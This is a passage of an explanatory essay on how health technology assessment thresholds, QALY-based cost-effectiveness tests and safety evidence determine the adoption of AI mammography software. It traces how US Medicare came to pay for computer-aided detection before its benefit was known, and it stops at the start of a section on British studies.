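# How cost-effectiveness tests decide which high-stakes AI systems are used, and what they do with safety evidence

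## What cost-effectiveness tests and safety evidence each measure

Health systems, insurers and employers often decide whether to use an AI system by applying an economic test, which here means any rule that admits or rejects a system by comparing its costs with its benefits or savings. The most developed form is health technology assessment (HTA), the public process that judges whether a treatment, test or device is effective enough to justify its cost. Safety evidence shows how often a system causes harm, or fails to prevent it, in the setting where people use it. A low price and good safety evidence don't always go together. One program for reading X-rays may cost very little even though nobody has tried it on patients like those it will serve, while another may have done well in large trials but cost more than a health service will pay. Which program reaches patients depends on which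 test decision-makers use, and on how much of the safety evidence they include in the economic calculation.

Both tests have an unusually long record in breast screening. US regulators approved the first software for reading mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) in 1998, and several countries are now running trials of its machine-learning successors.

### Permission to sell, judgement of value, decision to pay

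Regulators, health technology assessment (HTA) bodies and payers make different decisions about a medical AI system, and their approvals are easy to confuse. A regulator decides whether the system can be sold. In the United States this is the Food and Drug Administration, and in Britain it is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Its staff assess whether a device is safe and performs as its maker says for a stated purpose, without considering price. An HTA body judges value. In England, committees at the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compare a product with existing practice, known as the comparator, and advise the National Health Service (NHS) on whether to use it. A payer, such as a hospital, a national programme or an insurer, then decides whether to pay for it.

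These decisions are only loosely connected. Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), who have assessed products for NICE, point out in *NICE's early value assessment* that makers of medical devices have not had to estimate cost-effectiveness to enter the British market. A hospital can therefore buy a device that has a regulator's permission but has not been judged for cost-effectiveness. NICE's committees, however, do not normally recommend a product for uses outside its regulatory approval, according to the manual for technology appraisals, NICE's most formal type of evaluation.

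Favourable judgements also vary in how far they bind the payer. NHS commissioners must normally fund a technology within three months of a positive technology appraisal. Lovell and colleagues note that commissioners have no such duty after a recommendation for early use, a conditional approval that lets the NHS use a product for a limited period while its maker collects specified evidence. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Value based procurement for medical technology* (2026) gives NHS buyers a framework for assessing what a device offers apart from its price. In breast screening, the UK National Screening Committee reviews proposed changes to the national programmes, a process described in its *Artificial intelligence* blog.

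### How the economic test works

HTA bodies measure health in quality-adjusted life years. One QALY equals one year of life in full health, so two years at half of full health also make one QALY. Analysts estimate the average QALYs and the average cost per patient, with the new system and with the comparator, over a period long enough to catch every important difference, which often means a lifetime. From these four numbers they calculate the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), the extra cost of an option divided by the extra QALYs it brings:

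ICER = (cost of new option − cost of comparator) ÷ (QALYs with new option − QALYs with comparator)

They then compare the ICER with a threshold, the most the health system will pay for one extra QALY. The threshold is needed because the budget is fixed, so money for a new product comes out of care for other patients. If that care would have produced a QALY for less, the purchase lowers the population's overall health. Ideally the threshold would equal the cost of a QALY in the displaced care. NICE acknowledges in its manual that it lacks the information to calculate this precisely, and uses a range.

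For technology appraisals, that range rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. The government confirmed the rise on 1 December 2025 and it took effect on 1 April 2026, according to *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*, an analysis by the consultancy Maple Health Group. The government also gave ministers the power to set the threshold from then on. In *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care calls the threshold a matter of public policy. The document replies to 203 consultation responses, and many respondents were worried about political interference.

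Most AI products, however, come under a different part of NICE, the HealthTech programme for devices, diagnostics and software. Its manual, NICE (2025), still has the old range of £20,000–£30,000. In its published answers on the change, NICE says that the new range covers only technology appraisals and that it is waiting for the government's decision on the rest. The same AI system could therefore face a different threshold depending on which programme evaluates it. Neither programme treats the threshold as a strict cutoff. When the cost-effectiveness estimate is below the bottom of the range, committees normally base their decision on it. Above that point, they look harder at how certain the estimate is, at benefits the model has left out and at health inequalities.

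Net monetary benefit puts the same comparison in a single figure for each option:

Net monetary benefit = (QALYs × threshold) − cost

The option with the highest figure passes. Suppose existing practice costs £1,000 per patient and yields 10.00 QALYs, and the threshold is £20,000 per QALY. System A improves health at extra cost, while System B saves money but produces slightly worse health.

| | Cost per patient | QALYs per patient | ICER against existing practice | Net monetary benefit |
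|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | £1,000 | 10.00 | – | £199,000 |
| System A | £1,300 | 10.02 | £15,000 spent per QALY gained | £199,100 |
| System B | £700 | 9.99 | £30,000 saved per QALY lost | £199,100 |

Systems A and B rank equally on the economic test because both beat existing practice by £100. Yet System A gives the average patient about a week of healthy life, while System B takes away nearly four days.

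### The four combinations of health and cost

Any new option falls into one of four boxes, which economists usually draw as the quadrants of a graph called the cost-effectiveness plane.

| | Costs more than existing practice | Costs less than existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Better health** | Passes if the cost per QALY gained is below the threshold (System A) | Passes outright: the new option "dominates" |
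| **Worse health** | Fails outright: existing practice dominates | Passes if the saving per QALY lost is above the threshold (System B) |

The hardest cases for this subject are in the cheaper-but-worse corner, which is at the bottom right here and in the south-west of the economists' graph. Software that takes over work from salaried staff is likely to save money but may do the work slightly less well. In both its manuals, NICE tells committees to apply the usual range in this corner. The ICER is harder to interpret there because a high number now counts in the product's favour, which is partly why NICE recommends presenting net benefit alongside it.

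The argument for accepting System B is that its £300 saving would, at £20,000 per QALY, fund 0.015 QALYs for other patients, more than the 0.01 QALYs (about four days in full health) that its own patients lose. B would fail the test if its patients lost more than 0.015 QALYs. The argument assumes that the saving is spent on other care that produces a QALY for every £20,000. Even then, the health gains would go to different patients from those who lose health under B.

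A higher threshold makes the test stricter for products that are cheaper but worse for health than existing practice. At £30,000 per QALY, System B only ties with existing practice, while System A's lead grows to £300. NICE presented the April 2026 threshold increase as a way to give patients better access to treatments, but it also means that a cheaper but worse product going through a technology appraisal has to save more money for each QALY lost.

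Everything so far assumes that analysts know which box a product belongs in, which they need safety evidence to determine. This matters most in NICE's shorter procedure, cost comparison. If a committee is sufficiently certain that a product's clinical benefits at least match the comparator's, the analysis can leave out QALYs and count only costs. The HealthTech manual says that products which then save money or cost the same are "generally considered cost effective". If the committee is wrong about the benefits, the analysis treats a cheaper but worse product as merely cheaper, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

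### How a mammogram is read

A person reading a screening mammogram decides whether to clear the woman until her next appointment or recall her for more tests, such as ultrasound or a biopsy. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Britain and much of Europe use double reading, in which two people read each mammogram independently and a further reading settles any disagreement. The NHS invites women from 50 up to their 71st birthday every three years and took 1.95 million mammograms in 2023–24 (Hill and Roadevin, 2026, *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*). With double reading, that makes almost four million readings a year, in a country that is 29% short of consultant radiologists.

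Two kinds of software are used to read mammograms. The older kind, computer-aided detection (CAD), marks suspicious areas on the image and leaves the decision to a human reader. American insurers paid for CAD long before anyone had established whether it helped patients. The newer kind, an AI reader, uses machine learning to score the whole mammogram and can replace a human reader. Whether either kind saves money depends partly on how many people normally read each mammogram. An AI reader can save a salary by replacing one of two readers, but software that assists a radiologist who reads alone is an added expense.

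Two measures describe how accurate a reader is. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader clears. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* gives typical Swedish figures. Of 1,000 women who attend, radiologists recall about 30 and find cancer in 6. Another 2 have an interval cancer, which a doctor diagnoses after a normal result and before the next appointment. If both of those count as misses, sensitivity is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Specificity is 968 out of 992, about 98%. Because so few women have cancer, a study needs a great many participants to distinguish a difference of one missed cancer per thousand women from chance.

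Interval cancers are the most direct sign that screening has failed someone, but a reader's mistake is not always the cause. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs of disease in 37 cases and none in the other 82. Rates also vary between programmes, from 0.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 women according to *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, and programmes differ in how long they leave between appointments. Comparing raw rates between countries is therefore a poor way to judge which readers, human or AI, are better.

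The opposite failure is overdiagnosis, which means detecting a cancer that would never have caused the woman any trouble in her lifetime. She may have surgery and radiotherapy for nothing, and the failure is harder to see because her case counts as a success in a table of accuracy. A system that finds more cancers has therefore not necessarily done more good. Researchers still dispute how common overdiagnosis is.

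### Kinds of safety evidence, from weaker to stronger

The easiest evidence to gather is accuracy on stored images. Researchers run the software on old mammograms from women whose later medical history they know. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, pooled such results using the AUC, the probability that the software scores a random mammogram with cancer above a random one without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The average AUC was about 0.89, but the plausible range for a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96, and neither study year nor study design explained the spread. The review concludes that a new programme cannot rely on the average without local validation, which means a test on people, sites and workflows like its own, using data independent of those used to develop the software.

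A deeper limitation of testing AI on stored images is that nobody acts on the result. In the Swedish study of interval cancers, the researchers called their estimate of how many of these cancers AI might prevent only theoretical, because they could not know how radiologists would respond to the AI's scores and marks.

Prospective accuracy studies run the software on mammograms as women come in for screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes British research that tested one AI system on stored images from five NHS services and then in a live trial deployment. Hill and Roadevin explain that the live step matters for economics as well as safety, because consensus rules and workflow limits can shrink the changes in recalls, biopsies and workload predicted from stored images. They therefore based their own model on ScreenTrustCAD,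 a Swedish study in which two radiologists and an AI reader assessed the same women. This paired design shows which cancers each reader flags, but not how women fare when a programme relies on the AI reader alone, because the radiologists could catch cancers the AI missed.

A randomised trial can, because it assigns women by chance to one way of reading mammograms or another and follows both groups. Such trials are scarce, partly because they are expensive and slow and the software changes quickly. By the end of 2025, according to the same ten-year review, one randomised trial had shown that AI increased cancer detection, in one country and with one system. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* calls the randomised trial the gold standard but considers it impractical to run one for every vendor and version. The British EDITH trial will test five systems at once.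 It is planned to include 660,000 women, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025).

The outcome a trial measures matters as much as its design. Detected cancers can be counted quickly, but overdiagnosis inflates the total. A fall in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening appointments, is more convincing, as is a fall in cancers found at an advanced stage. Deaths from breast cancer are the outcome that ultimately matters, but they take many years to accumulate, and the AI version on trial will probably be obsolete by then.

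Monitoring in use is the last evidence to be collected, but not clearly the strongest. Without a comparison group, it is weaker than a randomised trial at showing what caused a change, but it is the only evidence about how the current version of the software performs for the women it now serves. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) recommends regulation over the whole life of a product. Ministers accepted all 44 of its recommendations in October 2026, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*.

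### Where the two meet

Analysts mostly enter safety evidence into the economic model as a number. NICE's HealthTech manual acknowledges that few trials follow patients from a diagnostic test through to their final health, so analysts link separate studies of the test's accuracy, the treatment that follows a result, and survival after treatment. A sensitivity of 85% yields the same expected QALYs whether it comes from stored images or a randomised trial. A careful analyst will put a wider margin of uncertainty around the figure from stored images, but the ICER and the net monetary benefit are calculated from averages, which a wider margin need not change.

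Evidence quality affects the decision mainly through the committee's judgement. NICE's appraisal manual sets no fixed hierarchy of studies. Under the manual, committees should give more weight to designs that minimise bias, be more cautious when they are less certain, and consider how likely a wrong decision is and how it would affect patients. For HealthTech, NICE adds that certainty should be in proportion to the risk to patients and the effect on NHS resources. A committee can use these instructions to reject a product whose ICER looks excellent. An insurer or hospital that runs the same calculation without a committee has no step for judging evidence quality unless it adds one.

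## How US mammography software was paid for before its benefit was known

American payers began paying for computer-aided detection (CAD) without calculating its cost-effectiveness. In December 2000, two years after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first product, Congress told Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, to pay extra for CAD. By 2015, radiologists were using it on more than 90% of US mammograms. The large studies of whether it helped women appeared between 2007 and 2015, when CAD was already routine.

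### What the FDA approved

The 1998 product was ImageChecker, made by the Californian company R2 Technology. Clinic staff scanned a film mammogram, and the software marked areas that looked like a tumour or the specks of calcium that can accompany one. The radiologist was supposed to read the film unaided, look at the marks, and then look at the film again.

Promising results on test sets led to the approval. A test set is a collection of mammograms that researchers have selected, usually so that many of them show cancer. The early studies measured sensitivity, the share of those cancers that the software marked. *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD* (Yee, 2015) reports that the high sensitivities in these studies did not carry over to clinics. One reason is that the test-set results counted cancers that a radiologist would have found anyway. The other is false marks. In ordinary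 screening, radiologists find cancer in 4 or 5 of every 1,000 women. On the most optimistic estimate, the software would raise that figure by a fifth, or about one more cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it.

The optimistic estimate came from studies done after approval, some of them at a single centre. Freer and Ulissey (2001), for instance, studied 12,860 women at one community breast centre. In this kind of study, the radiologist records an opinion without CAD, then immediately looks at the software's marks and records a second opinion. Any cancer found only in the second opinion counts as a gain. An advantage of this design is that the same person reads the same mammogram both times. But it measures what the marks add to a careful unaided reading, and it can't show whether radiologists read less carefully once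 they are used to having the marks.

### How Congress came to require the payment

The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Mammography and Beyond* (2001) describes the criteria that Medicare's agency, then called the Health Care Financing Administration, proposed in 2000 for deciding which new products and services to pay for. Its staff would first ask whether evidence showed a medical benefit for a defined group of patients, and whether Medicare already covered a beneficial alternative. If Medicare did, they would ask whether the new service was substantially better or, if only as good, whether it would cost the same or less. CAD would have had difficulty meeting these criteria, because Medicare already covered mammograms read without it and nobody had shown in ordinary clinics that it improved women's outcomes.

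CAD took a different route, through Congress. According to *The economics of breast imaging*, Congress itself set Medicare's rates for screening mammograms at the time, and equipment manufacturers lobbied it. Bills introduced in September 2000 proposed higher payments for new mammography technology, chiefly machines that record images digitally instead of on film. Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital mammography payments bill splits vendors and ACR* lists the supporters as two manufacturers, GE Medical Systems and Fischer Imaging, and a patient charity, the Susan G. Komen Foundation. Fischer's chief executive expected Medicare's agency to take longer and thought it might set a worse rate. The charity's policy director thought digital mammography had "amazing potential" and noted that it would let clinics in remote areas send images to specialists elsewhere.

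The American College of Radiology, the radiologists' professional body, opposed the plan. Its chairman wrote to the House of Representatives that the provision could suggest that "corporate interests, rather than scientific study" would determine what was medically appropriate. The college also had a financial interest, because most of its members still read film and wanted higher rates for all mammograms. A preliminary study of seven large institutions had found that Medicare's payment would need to triple for the institutions to break even.

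Congress passed the law in mid-December. AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*, a news report from the following week, gives the terms. Medicare would pay an extra $15 whenever a clinic converted a film mammogram to a digital image and analysed it with software that identified possible problem areas. The wording was general, but R2's was the only such system the FDA had approved for breast imaging. Medicare began paying in 2001, and further payment changes under the same law took effect in January 2002.

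Fenton and colleagues later used Medicare records to trace how CAD spread, and suggested why Congress had agreed. Health Imaging's *AIM*, a report on that study, summarises their reasons. Manufacturers saw Medicare coverage as critical to early sales. Members of Congress knew that women named breast cancer as a leading health worry, and may have feared appearing to deny them an advance. Congress had also closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, which left it without an independent body to review medical evidence.

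No one had the job of asking whether CAD was worth its cost. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council explain that neither the FDA nor Medicare's agency had authority to review the cost-effectiveness of devices, and that private insurers were not explicitly using such analyses either. They trace this partly to the absence of a fixed national health budget like Britain's or Canada's. They also discuss conditional coverage, an insurer's equivalent of NICE's conditional approval for early use, but Congress created the CAD fee without waiting for more data. In the same book they warn, aptly as it turned out, that once clinics have adopted a technology, financial interests and political pressure make it hard to withdraw, even if no evidence supports it.

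### Why a fee per scan made CAD pay

For a clinic, the new fee turned CAD into an investment with a calculable return:

Mammograms needed to recover the price = purchase price ÷ (fee per mammogram − extra staff cost per mammogram)

The purchase price could exceed $100,000, according to MD+DI's *Do Unproven CAD Tools Get the Benefit of Reimbursement?* (2010). Medicare's fee rose from the original $15 to $19.13 in 2003, on top of a basic $85.65 for the mammogram, and had fallen to roughly $7 by 2015. Many private insurers were then paying over $20. With staff costs left out, the formula gives these results:

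| Fee per mammogram | Purchase price | Mammograms needed |
|---|---|---|
| $15 (Medicare, law of 2000) | $100,000 | about 6,700 |
| $19.13 (Medicare, 2003) | $100,000 | about 5,200 |
| $7 (Medicare, 2015) | $100,000 | about 14,300 |
| $20 (private insurers, 2015) | $100,000 | 5,000 |

The formula does not depend on whether CAD finds cancers, so a clinic whose software marked areas at random would have recovered its money just as fast. False alarms did not count against the investment either, because a clinic that did the follow-up imaging could bill for that too.

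Joshua Fenton, a family physician and researcher at the University of California, Davis, who led most of the large studies of CAD, estimated that a clinic would break even after about 5,000 mammograms. He told the reporter Brendon Nafziger that everything after that would be "money in the bank". In Nafziger (2010), *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision*, Fenton also describes the fee as compensation for the radiologist's work in checking the marks and reconsidering the film. Nafziger adds that staff spent time feeding film into the scanner, and that a radiologist slowed by the marks would read fewer mammograms in a day. If those costs came to $10 per mammogram, a clinic earning $19.13 for each one would need nearly 11,000 mammograms to recover $100,000. The spread of digital mammography later removed the scanning step.

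Mary Robinson, marketing director of the CAD company iCAD, also disputed the figures. She told MD+DI in 2010 that an average system cost $50,000 or less and that Medicare paid about $12 per mammogram, which she did not consider a tremendous incentive. But at those prices, a clinic would cover the cost of a system with about 4,200 mammograms, fewer than it would need on Fenton's figures.

### From under 5% to over 90% of mammograms

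In Medicare records, 4.8% of women had CAD applied to their mammograms in 2001, three years after FDA approval, and 26.9% did in 2003, Health Imaging reports. Rao, Levin and colleagues (2010), in *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?*, found that the number of screening mammograms paid for by Medicare grew by only 2% between 2004 and 2008, while the number with CAD grew by 91%, from 2.3 million to 4.3 million. In 2008, CAD was used in 74% of these mammograms. Imaging Technology News (2015) puts the share at over 90% for all US mammograms.

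The timing is consistent with payment driving adoption but does not prove it. Radiologists may have heard more about CAD in those years, or found the evidence more persuasive. Some doubted that their colleagues would base the decision on business considerations. Fenton also acknowledged that radiologists feared missing a cancer, a motive unrelated to fees. By 2010, Robinson was hearing from clinicians that CAD had become a standard of care. Radiologists who believe this may fear blame if they miss a cancer without using the software, whatever the studies find.

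The usual estimate of the annual cost, over $400 million, comes from a 2015 study by Constance Lehman, a breast radiologist, and colleagues. The study's inputs allow a rough check. The FDA estimated that Americans had 38.8 million mammograms a year. About 80% were for screening, and about 83% of those were digital and read with CAD, which makes nearly 26 million. These would cost about $180 million at $7 each and about $515 million at $20, so the published figure fits a mixture of Medicare and private fees. It counts only the fees, not the extra tests and treatment that followed from the software's marks.

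### The first large study and its critics

Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of CAD in ordinary American practice in April 2007. They linked cancer registries to records of 429,345 screening mammograms, performed from 1998 to 2002 on 222,135 women at 43 clinics in three states. Seven of the clinics began using CAD in that period, so the researchers could compare their results before and after the change, and also compare them with the 36 clinics that never used it.

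With CAD, specificity at the seven clinics fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so 3 more of every 100 women without cancer got a positive result. Biopsies rose by a fifth, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that difference could easily have been due to chance, and the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. The researchers calculated that CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer it found. They estimated that it could add $550 million a year to the national cost of screening, including follow-up tests.

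Defenders of CAD responded the same day. Ridley (2007) collected their objections, several of them substantial, in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. The clinics with CAD had used early versions of the software. Their radiologists had less experience with mammography than those at the other clinics, and the women they screened were at lower risk. Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist in New York State, argued that these radiologists were still learning how to respond to the software's marks. Tommy Cupples, who had done research on CAD, thought the study could not settle the matter because it had not measured whether CAD found smaller or earlier-stage cancers.

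Fenton replied that the seven clinics had used CAD for 18 months on average, and that a learning period that long would itself matter. Leaving out each clinic's first three months barely changed the results. But only 156 women with cancer had mammograms at clinics using CAD, far too few to measure a modest change in sensitivity. The researchers estimated that a reliable answer would require about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD.

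Their next study covered more than 1.6 million mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 clinics in seven states from 1998 to 2006. Twenty-five of the clinics had adopted CAD and used it for 28 months on average, and clinics with CAD still supplied a minority of the mammograms. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and a figure below 1 means the outcome was less likely with CAD. The researchers adjusted for differences between the women, such as age and breast density.

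| Outcome | Odds ratio with CAD | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.87 | Yes |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 1.06 | No |
| Sensitivity, invasive cancers only | 0.96 | No reliable difference |
| Any breast cancer detected | 1.01 | No |
| Invasive cancer found at stage I rather than later | 0.97 | No |
| Invasive tumour 15 mm or smaller rather than larger | 0.92 | No |

The last two rows show no sign of earlier detection, which answers Cupples's objection. The larger study also suggests that the 2007 paper overstated the harm. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity at the clinics that adopted CAD fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%, while recalls rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. More experience or better software may explain the improvement. Even so, more women were recalled unnecessarily, with no measurable gain in cancer detection.

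### Earlier detection or overdiagnosis?

CAD did seem to find more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells fill a milk duct but have not invaded the tissue around it. DCIS often shows up as specks of calcium, which the software was good at marking. At the seven clinics in the 2007 study, DCIS rose from 28% to 37% of all cancers found.

Whether that benefits women depends on how the DCIS would have developed undetected. Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, told Ridley that most DCIS found by mammography would progress to invasive disease. Andy Smith of Hologic, which by then owned R2, objected to calling the detection of such early cancers a harm. Fenton thought too little was known about the natural course of DCIS to count every detected case as a success. Some cases would grow so slowly that the woman would never know of them, and regular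 mammograms would catch others soon enough without CAD.

Fenton's Medicare studies concern older women, for whom overdiagnosis is a greater risk because they are more likely to die of something else before the cancer would have harmed them. One study followed 163,099 women aged 67 to 89 who had 409,459 mammograms between 2001 and 2006. Yee's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study* reports that the odds of a DCIS diagnosis were 17% higher with CAD, while the overall rate of invasive cancer was the same. The ASCO Post's *Mammogram Tool Improves Some Breast Cancer Detection but Also Increases False Alarms* adds that further imaging rose by 19% and biopsies by 10% among women who did not have cancer.

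This study also contains the best large-scale evidence in CAD's favour. With the software, the odds of being diagnosed with stage I invasive cancer were 6% higher, and the odds of being diagnosed at stages II to IV were 8% lower. One would expect this pattern if CAD caught dangerous tumours sooner, but it conflicts with the results from the 90 clinics. Neither study followed women long enough to show whether fewer died.

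A later analysis of Medicare records estimated the cost of the extra tests and treatment that followed from CAD. Between 2001 and 2009, the share of screening mammograms read with CAD rose from 3.5% to 79.7%. According to The ASCO Post's *Effect of Computer-Aided Detection in Mammography Screening on Cost and DCIS Diagnosis*, Fenton and colleagues attributed 7.4% of breast biopsies and 11.9% of DCIS diagnoses to the software by the end of that period. They estimated that 4,612 more women had received treatment for DCIS over the period because of it. Nobody knows how many of those women needed the treatment. CAD cost Medicare about $279 million, made up of $163 million in fees, $54 million for follow-up tests and procedures, and $62 million for treating DCIS. For every dollar in fees, Medicare paid another 71 cents for follow-up and treatment. The total cost was about $60,000 for each additional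 woman treated.

### The same radiologists with and without CAD

All the studies so far used film mammograms, looked at older patients, or compared clinics that might have differed in other ways. Lehman's study, published in September 2015, used digital mammograms from 323,973 women aged 40 to 89, taken between 2003 and 2009 at 66 clinics. Radiologists read 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without. The researchers counted any cancer diagnosed within a year of a mammogram, or before the next one if that came sooner.

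| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 mammograms | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 mammograms | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Only the DCIS figures differ by more than chance would easily explain. The drop in specificity seen in the earlier studies was gone, but there was still no gain. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results.

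Of the 271 radiologists, 107 had read some mammograms with CAD and some without, usually because they worked at more than one clinic. Comparing each radiologist's results with and without CAD removes the effect of differences in skill between readers, which had been a problem in earlier research. These radiologists missed about 10 in every 100 cancers without the software (a sensitivity of 89.6%) and about 17 with it (83.3%).

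A likely explanation is that radiologists came to rely on the marks. CAD does not mark every cancer, and a radiologist who half-notices something odd may take the absence of a mark as a second opinion that nothing is wrong. An experiment that Taplin and colleagues published in 2006 supports this explanation. When CAD had failed to mark a visible tumour without calcium specks, radiologists were significantly less likely to judge it abnormal. Carl D'Orsi, a co-author of the 2007 study who also advised R2 and held shares in it, had warned Ridley that radiologists should complete their own reading first and never drop a suspicion because the software had not marked it.

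The finding is weaker than it looks, though. These radiologists used CAD for most of their work and read only 45,990 mammograms without it. At the study's overall rate of about 5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, those would have included about 230 cancers, so a gap of six percentage points amounts to roughly 15 cancers. The confidence interval for the effect runs from a large drop to almost none. The mammograms read without CAD also came disproportionately from particular clinics, and Lehman and colleagues advised caution about a result from a subgroup. No one observed the radiologists at work, so the claim that they relied on CAD's marks is an inference.

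The main comparison has its own limits. Women whose mammograms were read with CAD were 83% white and non-Hispanic, against 49% of the others, so the two groups might also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Radiologists might also have used CAD for harder cases. 2 Minute Medicine's *Computer aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography* adds that the study did not record which CAD product each clinic used. Only a randomised trial could have excluded such explanations, and the one large trial was European and compared CAD with a second human reader. Still, defenders of CAD after 2015 had to assume that hidden differences between women or clinics had masked a real benefit in study after study.

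Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, had argued instead that CAD would become increasingly important to radiologists if its designers attended to the problems that had come to light. Their argument depends on future improvements, so it is not a reason to pay for the software clinics already had.

### Would an economic test have stopped it?

Whether a cost-effectiveness test would have kept CAD out depends on the evidence analysts would have used. The calculation below uses Medicare's 2003 fee of $19.13 and assumes, for illustration, that finding a cancer with CAD gives a woman half a QALY more than finding it later. American analysts around 2001 generally regarded $50,000 per QALY as acceptable. The middle row uses pooled results from earlier research. Karla Kerlikowske, a screening researcher at the University of California, San Francisco,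 cited those results in an editorial that Health Imaging described.

| Evidence | Extra cancers found per 100,000 women | Fees per extra cancer | Fees per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most optimistic early estimate | 100 | $19,000 | $38,000 |
| Kerlikowske's pooled estimate (2010) | 50 | $38,000 | $77,000 |
| Lehman's study (2015) | 0 | No gain | Fails at any threshold |

CAD passes the cost-effectiveness test on the early estimate. Adding the cost of false alarms would make it look worse, since on Kerlikowske's figures every 50 extra cancers detected came with 1,190 false positives and 80 biopsies of healthy women. But an analyst in 2001 who trusted the single-centre results could have defended the fee with a calculation that looked sound. To reject CAD then, a committee would have had to decide that the one-fifth increase in cancers detected in one clinic's study was not believable for the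 whole country.

An economic test would also have helped by making someone write down the assumed benefit as a number. If later studies had contradicted that number, the payer would have had a reason to reopen the decision. Congress created the fee without one. Medicare kept paying it for almost ten years after Fenton's first large study appeared in 2007.

### The end of the fee and the start of charges for AI

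In an editorial published with Lehman's study, Fenton called on Congress to rescind the Medicare benefit. Congress did not, but Medicare stopped paying separately for each use of CAD at the start of 2017, when a change in billing rules included it in the payment for the mammogram. A clinic now receives the same amount whether or not it uses the software, so it can recover the expense only by saving radiologists' time, attracting more patients or charging patients for it.

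Under these rules, AI software that helps a radiologist interpret a mammogram generally counts as CAD for billing, so it earns no additional Medicare fee. By the mid-2020s some clinics were charging patients instead. RadNet, a large chain of imaging centres, offered women an optional AI reading for $40, which insurance did not cover. That is more than twice the most Medicare paid for CAD in the years described here.

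A patient fee improves on the arrangement of 2000 in that no woman pays for the software unless she chooses to, but it is otherwise a weaker check. An insurer can demand studies before it pays, whereas a woman at a reception desk has only minutes to decide whether an AI reading is worth $40, and her main source of information is the clinic selling it. The clinic's return again depends on how many women say yes, not on how many cancers the software finds. Optional fees also make the software harder to evaluate. Women who pay may be wealthier, more worried or at higher risk than women who decline, so finding more cancers among them does not show that AI made the difference.

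The technology has changed more than the payment problem has. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* explains that older CAD relied on image features that engineers designed by hand, while newer systems learn from the images which features matter. CAD's poor record is therefore little guide to how accurate an AI reader will be, but it is more relevant to how radiologists behave. American radiologists still mostly read alone with software as an aid, the arrangement in which Lehman's 107 radiologists appeared to miss more cancers. A good result from a European programme with two human readers would not settle whether American radiologists also miss more cancers when they use AI.

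The route that CAD took is narrower now but still open. A 2008 law lets Medicare's agency add preventive services based on evidence, and the agency showed it would use such powers to refuse coverage when it declined to cover virtual colonoscopy, a scan for bowel cancer. But Congress kept its own power to add benefits, and Health Imaging reports that Fenton and colleagues expected advocates of new technologies to turn to Congress if the agency seemed unhelpful. Medicare still can't apply a test like NICE's to these technologies, because the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars it from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

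## How Britain compared the same kind of software with a second human reader

British screening units could not claim a fee for using CAD, so its makers had to give the NHS another reason to buy it. The breast screening programme already paid two people to read every mammogram, and it could drop the second reader if one reader with CAD did as well as two. This was a harder test than CAD had faced in the United States, because the software had to match the benefit of a second reader and cost less. Double reading finds between 4% and 14% more cancers than single reading, according to studies cited in ecancer's *Study shows that computer-aided detection has a role to play*.

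The NHS had good reason to want CAD to succeed, because readers were scarce and in 2004 the screening programme had begun inviting women up to age 70 instead of 64. In Cancer Research UK's *Mammograms read by computers will boost cancer detection and reduce doctors’ workload* (2008), the screening researcher Stephen Duffy says that women in some areas waited more than three years for an invitation because there were too few readers. Fiona Gilbert, the Aberdeen radiologist who led the main British trials, hoped to use the time CAD saved to invite women aged 47 to 50 and 70 to 73 as well, about 30% more women than before.

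### Early British studies

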